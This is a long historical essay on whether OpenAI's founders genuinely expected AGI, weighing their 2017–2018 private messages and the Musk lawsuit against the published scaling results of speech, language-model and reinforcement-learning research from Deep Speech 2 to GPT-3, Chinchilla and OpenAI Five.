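OpenAI said in a March 2024 post that its founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. The messages from 2017 describe a smaller, more gradual need. In private notes from that November, which came out through the lawsuit, Brockman wrote that OpenAI could need at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money wouldn't make it move faster at that point.

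Brockman connected timelines with fundraising more openly than anyone. In January 2018 he told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might really happen within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a nonprofit and be seen to provide a public good. It also had to put increasing effort into the safety problem rather than use it as the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed elsewhere.

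The document strongly supports the critics' case because it treats ethics as an asset. But under the same heading, Brockman also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI wouldn't destroy the world in a close race. He seems to have seen no conflict between believing in the danger and benefiting from a reputation for taking it seriously. Three months later, OpenAI made a similar promise about racing in its public Charter.

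### The dispute over control

The founders needed money, so in the summer of 2017 they planned a for-profit company, and they then had to decide who would run it. In August, Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, recorded that Brockman and Sutskever had one firm condition, an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk wanted more than half the shares, according to OpenAI, and proposed a board on which he would appoint four of the first seven members. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that his influence would fall to about 25% as the board grew to 16.

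On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a long email on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, might create one, and argued that it therefore made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked whether AGI was truly Altman's main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

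Here the founders were privately explaining one another's behavior by self-interest, while treating the danger as real. They feared what a person might do with AGI, rather than an AGI with bad goals. This fear also served their interests, because limiting Musk's power would increase their own. They offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, but they were negotiating and may not have meant it.

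Near the end, Brockman and Sutskever made an admission that is harder to explain away. They said they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, which was why they hadn't objected to Musk's control sooner. They compared their mistake to that of AI experts who dismiss safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". So self-interest did affect their behavior, and by their own account it had made them less careful about the danger. Their comparison, made in 2017, also linked expecting AGI with worrying about it, as Clark later did.

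OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a phone call that same month, in which Musk says that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground" as they move away from being a nonprofit. He was thinking at least partly about how the change would look. Sutskever suggests that the new company's mission should be to minimise existential risk "by building friendly AGI". "Friendly" was MIRI's word, so Sutskever was using the language of AI-risk writing on a call with no public audience.

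Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing the company and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, while Musk presented himself as the defender of the original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever, who had also been critical of Altman in 2017, testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

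The verdict did not settle any of this. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground. She had already told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). The lawsuit is useful to historians for its documents, but these need careful reading because both sides chose extracts that helped them. OpenAI published Brockman's notes because it thought Musk's lawyers had quoted them unfairly.

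### Telling conviction from advantage

Private statements are the most useful evidence of what someone believed when the writer had nothing to gain from the reader. If short timelines had been mainly for show, the founders should have sounded more confident in public than in private. Sutskever sounded more confident in private. In July 2017 he privately gave a schedule of six to eight years, but in early 2019 he told a podcast audience that human-level AI might take tens of years. His private reader was a donor, however, so the comparison shows only that he wasn't saving his boldest claims for the public. His February 2016 email is better evidence of honesty, because in it he played down the prospect of AGI to a man who was funding the lab because he feared AGI.

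What researchers gave up is another test of their concern about AI. Sutskever turned down an offer of $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. His stake in the company is now worth about $7 billion and Brockman's around $30 billion, but they couldn't have counted on this in 2015, when they joined a nonprofit that had no shares to give them. The sacrifice was real and shows that Sutskever cared about the project, but a scientist who simply wanted to build AGI with people he admired might have made it too. What he or others gave up for safety when it conflicted with the lab's progress would be better evidence that they were afraid. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and the departures of 2020 come closer to that.

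In his November 2017 notes, Brockman applied the same test to Musk. Zilis had told him that Musk naturally wouldn't risk his personal money on OpenAI or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?"

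## What the speech and language results showed at the time

Sutskever's 2017 forecasts suited a lab that wanted more GPUs, but they could still have been reasonable. The reasonableness of expecting general AI depends on what experiments had shown by the date of each forecast. The technical papers are the best record of that, because researchers had to report numbers in them and couldn't know what would happen next.

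### Speech recognition in 2015

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reports the measurements behind the smooth trends that Amodei remembers from Baidu. Its 34 authors are listed alphabetically, which is the only reason his name comes first. Older speech recognisers chained together many hand-built parts. Baidu's team replaced most of them with one network, which takes in a chart of the sound's frequencies over time and gives a probability for each letter. The best English version had 11 layers and 100 million parameters. The same design also learned Mandarin, with few changes beyond a new output layer of about 6,000 characters.

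The team measured word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. To test how data affected the error rate, they trained a network with 68 million parameters on random samples of their recordings.

| Hours of training speech | Error, ordinary speech | Error, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
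| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei and colleagues described a power law in which speech recognition error falls by about 40% for each tenfold increase in training data. Error is therefore proportional to about D^(−0.22), where D is the amount of data, so halving it takes about 23 times as much speech. Starting from 12,000 hours, the team would have needed about 270,000 hours of transcribed speech, or 31 years of continuous recordings.

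The numbers don't quite fit a power law, though. Error on ordinary speech fell by 53% between 120 and 1,200 hours of training data, but by only 39% between 1,200 and 12,000, probably because the network stayed the same size and began to run out of capacity. Still, a reader who expected progress to level off could have cited the same five rows as evidence.

Larger networks also made fewer errors. With one type of network, going from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the error from 10.6% to 7.8%. But better design helped too. In a network fixed at 38 million parameters, using more layers and normalising the signals between them cut the error from 13.6% to 9.5%. By the 40% rule, getting the same improvement from data alone would have taken about five times as much.

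The team also paid people to transcribe the same recordings. The system made fewer errors than they did on three of four sets of clearly read speech, including one of newspaper articles, where its error rate was 3.6% and theirs was 5.0%. It did worse than they did on accented and noisy speech. Its error rate on British, Irish, Australian and similar accents was 13.6%, compared with 8.2% for the transcribers, and in real noise its error rate was nearly double theirs.

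Amodei and colleagues concluded that a speech system would keep improving with more labelled data. Their results supported that conclusion but little more, because they had varied the data by a factor of 100 and the size of the network by a factor of less than six, on a single task. The method's success in two very different languages suggested that it was general, but this was weak evidence for AGI.

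### Four tasks in 2017

Baidu's researchers next tested whether the pattern held beyond speech. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they took a leading network design and drew samples of its training data, each about twice as large as the last. They then searched for the network size that worked best on each sample, so that improvement would not level off merely because the network was too small. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

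Every task produced a power law, but the slopes differed widely. The last two columns below follow from the exponents.

| Task | Exponent *b* | Effect of ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% lower | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% lower | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% lower | 220 times |
| Predicting text by character | 0.094 | 19% lower | 1,600 times |
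| Predicting text by word | 0.066 | 14% lower | 36,000 times |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the figures for text are losses and the others are error rates. Even so, few people who saw these slopes in 2017 would have picked text prediction as the most likely route to general AI. Hestness and colleagues remarked that language models would need significantly more data to improve much. The slopes don't show two advantages of text. It was available in enormous quantities without needing labels, and a small fall in loss could reflect a large gain in what a model had learned.

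Another of their findings supports Amodei's "Big Blob" memo, which he dates to about the same time. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same slope. A better design lowered the error at every amount of data, but the team found nothing that made the line steeper.

Hestness and colleagues sketched the full curve in three regions. With very little data, a network can only guess. Their image classifiers, which had to choose among 1,000 kinds of object, did no better than chance until they had seen about 25 pictures of each. In the middle region, error follows the power law. With enough data, error should reach a floor, because some examples are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The researchers saw this floor only in toy problems. In the real tasks, their samples differed in size by a factor of a few hundred or a thousand, which was too narrow a range to tell how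 far away the floor was.

In the largest runs, error tended to drift above the predicted line. The team took this as a sign that they had tuned the network badly, which was reasonable because more tuning often closed much of the gap. But a researcher who treats every departure from the line as a mistake to fix will find it hard to notice when the trend has really stopped holding.

Baidu had found a general method, but each network still did one job, and nothing the speech recogniser learned helped the image classifier. Baidu's paper came out five months after Sutskever told Musk that AGI might arrive between 2023 and 2025, so he made that forecast without the best published evidence for smooth scaling.

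### GPT-1 and GPT-2

The evidence for general ability began with *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, which contains no scaling curve. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a single size of transformer, with 117 million parameters, to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished novels. They then fine-tuned this model, GPT-1, separately for each of 12 tests of language understanding. It set records on nine of them, often beating systems designed for a single test. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, it beat the previous record by 8.9 percentage points.

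To find where the gains came from, the researchers tested altered versions of the model. On one group of eight tests, the full model averaged 74.7, the same network without its training on novels averaged 59.9, and a version with an older recurrent design in place of the transformer averaged 69.1. Learning to predict the text of novels therefore improved results on tasks such as exam questions and film reviews, and the choice of design also mattered, though less.

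Radford and colleagues also tried the model on a few tasks without any fine-tuning. To judge whether a film review was favourable, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Scores on such tasks rose steadily during training, though the training did not target them. This small result bears more directly on AGI than any of the Baidu curves, because one network was learning several skills from one objective. It makes Amodei's reaction to GPT-1 easier to understand.

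Radford, Wu and colleagues tested the same idea at larger sizes with GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the text of 8 million web pages and did no fine-tuning. They reasoned that the web contains demonstrations of many tasks, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and that a large enough model would learn to do these tasks in order to predict the text.

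The largest model set records on seven of eight standard language modeling benchmarks. In one of them, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. Accuracy rose with model size, from 46% for the smallest of the four models to 55%, 60% and 63% for the larger ones.

On practical tasks GPT-2 was poor:

- Its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article.
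- Its translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. It did better into English, although the researchers had tried to remove all foreign text and only 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.
- It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest model managed less than 1%. Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right.
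- When asked who did something in a story, it often just gave a name from the text.

Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's performance without fine-tuning "far from use-able" in practice. In its public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and predicted that performance would rise further with more compute and data.

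GPT-2's results in 2019 gave both hopeful and sceptical readers some support. The model showed some ability on a wide range of tasks, and scores rose with model size on nearly every test. Even the largest version hadn't fully learned its training text, which suggested that a bigger one would do better. But on the LAMBADA test, each doubling in size had added about six points at first, then four, then three. Anyone who extended that pattern would have expected scores to level off well short of the human figure of 95% or more.

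### The scaling laws of January 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did for text prediction what Baidu had begun, over a far wider range. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that such models read. They fitted three power laws, each of which holds when neither of the other two quantities is holding the model back:

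- **Parameters:** loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), so ten times as many parameters cut it by 16%.
- **Data:** loss is proportional to D^(−0.095), so ten times as many tokens cut it by 20%.
- **Compute:** loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), so ten times the compute, spent in the best way, cuts it by 11%.

The fitted law for compute is L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050. C is compute in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second for a day. L is the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The formula gives a loss of 2.66 nats per token for one petaflop/s-day, 2.37 for ten and 2.11 for a hundred. A model with a loss of L gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L), so these losses correspond to 7.0%, 9.4% and 12.1%. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore raises this probability from about one in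 14 to about one in eight.

The result was impressive for its regularity, even though the return on compute looks small when put like that. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of departing from the trend at the upper end. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and varying one design feature by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. A lab could now estimate the loss it would get from a given budget.

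Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given loss. This partly answered Ng's 2015 objection that machines translated worse than humans despite having more data than any human. On the new evidence, this was partly because the machines were too small to learn efficiently. But OpenAI still trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person reading 16 hours a day about 30 lifetimes to read.

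The team said their laws had to fail eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly and so loss can't fall to zero. The laws also contradicted each other. Under the best use of compute, the amount of data grew so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that much data allowed. They calculated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance there.

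"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks. It also noted that a smooth fall in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in ability, just as smooth economic growth doesn't show which inventions lie behind it.

Some of the first readers of these results were already worried about AI risk. Kaplan's team thanked Christiano and Clark for discussions and comments, and the GPT-2 team thanked Steinhardt, who had been at the 2013 meeting with MIRI. Amodei guided Kaplan's project throughout, so when he estimated in 2019 that the chance of human-level AI was 50%, he had probably seen many of these results before they were public.

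### GPT-3 as a test of the prediction

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, the largest of them GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, partly to test whether the scaling law would hold beyond the data it was fitted to. They extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and found "only a slight (if any) departure" from it. By Kaplan's estimate of about six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3 took roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI had therefore come, in four months, within a factor of three of the compute at which the law was predicted to break down.

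Brown and colleagues also tested what tasks a model with lower loss could do. They gave GPT-3 a few worked examples of a task, then a new case, and let it continue the text without changing its parameters. GPT-3 could unscramble words, use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition, and do three-digit arithmetic. People found it hard to tell its news articles from human ones. On one large set of trivia questions it scored 71.2%, beating a fine-tuned system that could look up documents. On the factual questions that GPT-2 had done poorly on, it scored 29.9%.

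LAMBADA had by then become a test case in the argument about scale. Other researchers had noticed that doubling the size of a recent model improved its score by only 1.5%, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 76% without examples in the prompt, and to 86% with them. The critics had extrapolated fairly from the scores they had, but they were wrong because most of their evidence came from one way of posing the question, and larger models could make use of a better one.

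GPT-3 still struggled with some reading tests and with a deliberately difficult test of judging whether one statement follows from another. One of the reading tests used school exam questions, and GPT-1, a network about 1,500 times smaller, had set a record on it in 2018 after fine-tuning. On a test of finishing descriptions sensibly, GPT-3 scored 79%, compared with 96% for people and 86% for the best specialised system. A bug had also left some test questions in the training data. The team estimated that this made little difference on most tests, and marked or withheld the results where it might have mattered.

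### Why smooth loss and sudden abilities go together

On LAMBADA, presenting the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with worked examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%. No one could have predicted this reversal from the loss curve, where both models fall on the same line.

Part of the explanation is that loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and addition problems make up a tiny share of that text. A model could go from useless to reliable at addition while its average loss barely moved, and the average would fall just as smoothly if the model had improved at something else.

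Another part of the explanation is that errors compound over many steps. If a task takes ten steps and a mistake at any step ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The skill at each step improves gradually, but the share of correct final answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. A slow start can also happen in a single-step task, as it did with the image classifiers that did no better than chance until they had 25 pictures of each object.

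A flat score on a test doesn't show that scaling has failed there, because the score may rise later. But for the same reason, a falling loss can't be used to predict when a given ability will arrive, or whether it will. Amodei concedes this in his comparison with weather forecasting.

### From better prediction to general AI

To conclude from these papers that AGI was coming, a reader had to believe that loss would keep falling, that lower loss would bring useful abilities, and that models could learn from text the abilities needed for most intellectual work. Support for the first belief was modest in 2015 and strong by mid-2020, when an earlier prediction had come true. The second belief had almost no support before GPT-1. By GPT-3, dozens of tests gave it considerable support, though the gain on any one test remained hard to predict.

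The third belief went well beyond the data. Nearly all the tests required only a word, a choice or a short passage. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, and retained nothing from them afterward. Nobody could have tested it on a week's research or on running a project, the kind of work most people have in mind when they talk about matching human workers. A believer could reply that such work also leaves traces in text, but the loss curves had no bearing on that claim about what text contains.

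The published results justified taking AGI seriously by 2019 and arguably made it negligent not to by mid-2020. They don't justify Sutskever's confidence in 2014 or the timeline he gave in 2017. A researcher who read these papers in 2018 and expected better software rather than AGI was reading them correctly. If Sutskever was right, it was mainly because of his argument from the brain and his intuition about what networks could do.

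### The correction of 2022

OpenAI followed one recommendation from Kaplan's team that turned out to be mistaken. The team's formulas implied that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper co-written by Sutskever's former collaborator Oriol Vinyals, tested this by training over 400 models. It found that model size and data should increase equally, so a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text.

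The DeepMind team then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters. It used the same compute as the team's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion, but four times as much data. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, Kaplan's team had extrapolated from the early part of many training runs instead of letting them finish, which favoured large models that trained for fewer steps.

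The resulting rule of thumb, according to the survey, is 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. By the new rule, OpenAI should have spent the same compute on a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. The rule accounts only for the compute used in training. Developers now often train small models on far more text than it recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

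The mistake was in how labs allocated compute, and it didn't undermine the case for using more of it. Labs had been getting less from each run than they could have, so the early trend understated what scale could do. The correction also weakened the contradiction that had led Kaplan's team to expect a limit near a trillion parameters, because that contradiction came from data growing so slowly. But it made the supply of text a much tighter constraint, since a model ten times larger needs ten times as much text and the supply of good text is finite.

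Precise curves can still mislead. The 2020 fits were excellent within the range measured, but for two years researchers at the best-informed lab in the world drew the wrong practical lesson from them.

### How the extrapolation has held

Predictions of loss itself have been very good. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal company code that wasn't in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began. The result matched closely. The formula had changed since 2020 to L = *a* × C^*b* + *c*, where *b* is negative and *c* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. OpenAI claimed it could predict only some aspects of GPT-4's performance this way.

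Sutskever and Amodei, the two men who had bet most on scaling, now disagree about how much further it can go. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, only with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and thought they still generalised far worse than people. Three months later Amodei told Patel that he held the same hypothesis as in 2017. He thought larger training runs on text were still bringing gains, and that scaling up reinforcement learning had begun to bring the same steady improvement.

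AI capabilities have since moved in the direction both men predicted a decade ago. By late 2026, AI systems were proving famous conjectures and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results are far beyond anything in the GPT-3 paper, and they answer much of the doubt about whether skills learned from text could extend to long and difficult work. They don't settle the disagreement between Sutskever and Amodei, because the systems combine much larger models with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Amodei counts that as more scaling, with another objective that can keep rewarding improvement. Ng could point out that he asked for significantly different algorithms in 2015, and that Deep Speech 2 used neither the transformer nor reinforcement learning.

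## What reinforcement learning results and growing compute added

Reinforcement learning became part of the scaling view years before labs applied it to language models. The speech and text networks had all learned to predict data that people had already produced. In reinforcement learning, a network sees a situation, gives a probability to each available action and picks one. The situation changes, and eventually the network receives a reward, such as points for winning a game. Training then makes actions that led to more reward than expected more likely, and the others less likely. Nobody has to supply the right answers, but a reward at the end of a long game gives little information about which of thousands of moves earned it. If more compute helped here too, the pattern Amodei had seen at Baidu might extend beyond predicting data to systems that pursue goals, the kind that writers on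 AI risk had worried about.

### From one player to five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls a character with its own abilities, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their system made about 20,000 moves per game, compared with 150 in a game of Go.

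OpenAI began with one-on-one games of Dota 2. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), in early June 2017 its bot first beat a tester who ranked above only 15% of players. It won its first game against a semi-professional on 8 July, and on 11 August it beat a former world champion on stage. The bot learned by self-play, in which a network plays against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is and the games it learns from get better as it does. In *Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI stressed that the bot hadn't imitated people or searched through future moves, both of which AlphaGo had done.

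In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, the researcher Alex Irpan (2017) was impressed but careful, guessing that the bot could play only one hero, and only against that same hero. Visitors to the tournament then played more than 1,000 games against it and found several ways to win. One player won by getting a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers to chase him around the map until the bot's tower fell.

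The full game needed far more compute than the roughly 1,000 processor cores per experiment that Sutskever had reported to Musk in June 2017. A year later, OpenAI Five, which played as a team of five, trained on 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs and played 180 years' worth of Dota a day. It learned using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an existing OpenAI method that limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour, so a few lucky games can't ruin it. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions, which kept it from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies.

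The OpenAI team had expected long-term planning to need a new kind of algorithm, perhaps one that divides a task into smaller goals. In training, a reward *t* steps away counts for only γ^*t* of its full value, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.998, a reward loses half its value after 346 steps, or 46 seconds of Dota. The team raised γ to 0.9997, which lengthened this half-life to about five minutes, and the system still learned. OpenAI (2018) reported that this happened "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations".

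That admission is better evidence for the trend-first account than a later recollection would be, because it was written at the time researchers were changing their minds about scale. It also shows that some people at OpenAI, including some on its largest project, hadn't held the scaling view from the start. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, but an outsider interpreted the results in much the same way. Irpan (2018) saw no sign of a plateau in the learning curves and gave OpenAI about a 50% chance of beating a professional team that August.

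### Losing in 2018 and winning in 2019

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a strong team that included four former professionals, then lost a third in which the audience chose its heroes (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost both of its games at The International, Dota 2's main tournament, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and a group of Chinese stars. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, the human players sometimes trapped the bots in situations they hadn't learned to escape. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI said the system needed more training, bug fixes and less hand-written logic.

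On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. By then it had trained for ten months, played about 45,000 years of Dota and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. OpenAI (2019) attributed the system's progress since August 2018 to eight times as much training compute, and said scale was the improvement the problem had needed. Over the next week, OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, though people abandoned over 3,000 of those games.

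A follow-up experiment complicates that explanation. The team had trained a single network throughout the project, altering it more than 20 times as the game and the code changed. After the victory it trained a new network from scratch with the final settings. This took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original amount, and the new network beat the old one in over 98% of games. OpenAI's eightfold figure implies that the version that lost in 2018 had used about 100 petaflop/s-days. With the right settings, about 1.5 times that amount would probably have taken the team from losing to professionals to beating the champions. The project needed enormous compute, but the team spent much of the ten months finding out how to use it.

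Berner and colleagues also found that adding hardware sped up learning less than proportionally. Early in training, using eight times as many game positions for each update made learning only about 2.5 times as fast. They suggested that the same methods could solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams, as long as computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of games at once.

### A robot hand and the shortage of data

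Amodei thought robots were improving slowly because they had too little data. OpenAI's robotics team tried to make up for the shortage by generating data in a simulator. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the unmodified Dota training system to train a network to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand. They trained it in simulation because the physical hand was too slow and fragile to provide the millions of attempts the method required.

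No simulator matched the real hand exactly, so the team randomly varied friction, weight, gravity and many other properties of the simulation, hoping that a network that worked under all these conditions would also work on the real hand. Learning the task took about three years of simulated practice without the variation and 100 years with it. In simulation, the network trained with variation completed a median of 50 turns in a row, the most that the test allowed. On the real hand it completed 13, while a network trained without variation completed none.

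With eight times the hardware, the network learned to perform well in simulation about 5.5 times as fast. This supports Amodei's view that robotics can scale where data are plentiful. But the drop from 50 turns to 13 came from differences between the simulator and the real world, which longer training in the same simulator wouldn't remove. His "Big Blob" list includes the quality and range of data as well as the quantity, so it is consistent with the result, though quality was the hard part in robotics.

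The team went on to a Rubik's cube. Like Amodei, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that learning needs vast amounts of data, which are hard and expensive to collect on a physical robot. They trained a network in simulated worlds that became more varied as the network improved. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the achievement was in handling the cube. Researchers still use randomised simulation to get around the difficulty of collecting data. *DexMani* (2026) describes another robot hand that learned this way and then worked in the real world with no further training.

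### Predicting how much hardware a task can use

A lab with ten times as many chips gains little if it can't use them all on one training run. Networks learn from a batch of examples at a time. Training computes a slightly different change to the parameters from each example and applies the average. This average is mostly noise in a small batch and becomes more accurate as the batch grows, until adding more examples makes little difference. Since different chips can process different parts of a batch, the largest useful batch determines how many chips can work together efficiently.

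McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, showed how to estimate that limit from a quantity they called the gradient noise scale. In its simple form it is

*S* = tr(Σ) / |*G*|²

where *G* is the average change that all the data would suggest, and tr(Σ) measures how widely the suggestions of individual examples scatter around it. With a batch of *B* examples, each step makes 1/(1 + *S*/*B*) of the greatest possible progress. If *S* is 1,000, a batch of 100 makes 9% of that progress, a batch of 1,000 makes 50% and a batch of 10,000 makes 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size makes each step 5.5 times as productive, but the next makes it only 1.8 times as productive.

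"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" used the noise scale to predict the largest useful batch size, then compared these predictions with full training runs on images, text, Atari games and a one-on-one version of Dota. The largest useful batch varied from 20, for a network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million for five-player Dota. The noise scale usually predicted it to within about a factor of ten. The full test took too much compute to run on five-player Dota, so the batch size that the Dota team was already using served as a lower limit. The derivation also assumed that each step was the best possible size, and the paper called many of its assumptions unfounded. A rough rule that works across such a range is still useful for planning a large run.

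The noise scale rose as networks improved and was generally higher for harder tasks. In OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), the same three researchers inferred that future systems would be able to use even more chips at once, which removed one possible limit on growth. They said this emphasised the urgency of safety research. Joel Hestness, who had led Baidu's 2017 study of scaling, commented on a draft. Amodei and Kaplan now had a regularity that held for both prediction and reinforcement learning, a year before they fitted power laws to language models. Faster training makes more powerful models possible, but the noise scale didn't predict how capable a network would become.

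### "AI and Compute"

In May 2018 Amodei and his OpenAI colleague Danny Hernandez published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", which estimated the compute used to train the best-known AI systems. Where possible, they multiplied the number of operations a network performed on each example by the number of examples it processed in training. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of full speed. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Amodei's own Deep Speech 2 had used about 0.3 petaflop/s-days.

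From AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in late 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. It doubled slightly more than 18 times in a little over five years, or once every 3.4 months, which is more than a tenfold increase every year. Had compute doubled every two years, as it roughly did between 1959 and 2012, it would have grown only sixfold over the same period.

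Spending and the use of more chips in parallel drove most of the increase, and neither can grow at that rate for long. The largest runs in 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars. If compute grows tenfold each year, a run that needs $5 million of hardware will be followed three years later by one that needs $5 billion, unless chips get cheaper. The post acknowledged that cost would eventually slow the trend, but said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

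Growth in training compute slowed almost at once. The 300,000-fold figure implies that AlphaGo Zero took roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 appeared about two and a half years later and took roughly 3,600, about twice as much. At the earlier rate, the largest run would have grown more than 500-fold by then. Later estimates of the growth rate are lower but still very high. *Training Compute Thresholds* put growth since 2010 at about fourfold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, put growth for leading language models since 2020 at fivefold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 3,000, and tenfold growth by 100,000.

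The post also listed important results that had needed little compute, such as the transformer, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than a third as much as Deep Speech 2. Researchers were also finding ways to do the same tasks with less compute. Hernandez later estimated that these had made training 25 times as efficient since 2012, according to Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*.

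"AI and Compute" links the trend to concern more directly than almost any other document of the period. It argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use immediately. But it assumed that rapid progress would be dangerous, which Amodei had believed for years. Hernandez had advised Open Philanthropy on forecasting before he joined OpenAI, and by 2020 he worked on one of the lab's safety teams. He told Koehler and colleagues that people discussing what AI could do now kept talking past those discussing what it might do later, and that he wanted to give both groups some measurements. So at least one of the two people who measured the trend was already worried, and both used it to explain why others should pay attention now.

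### Practice, simulators and narrow skill

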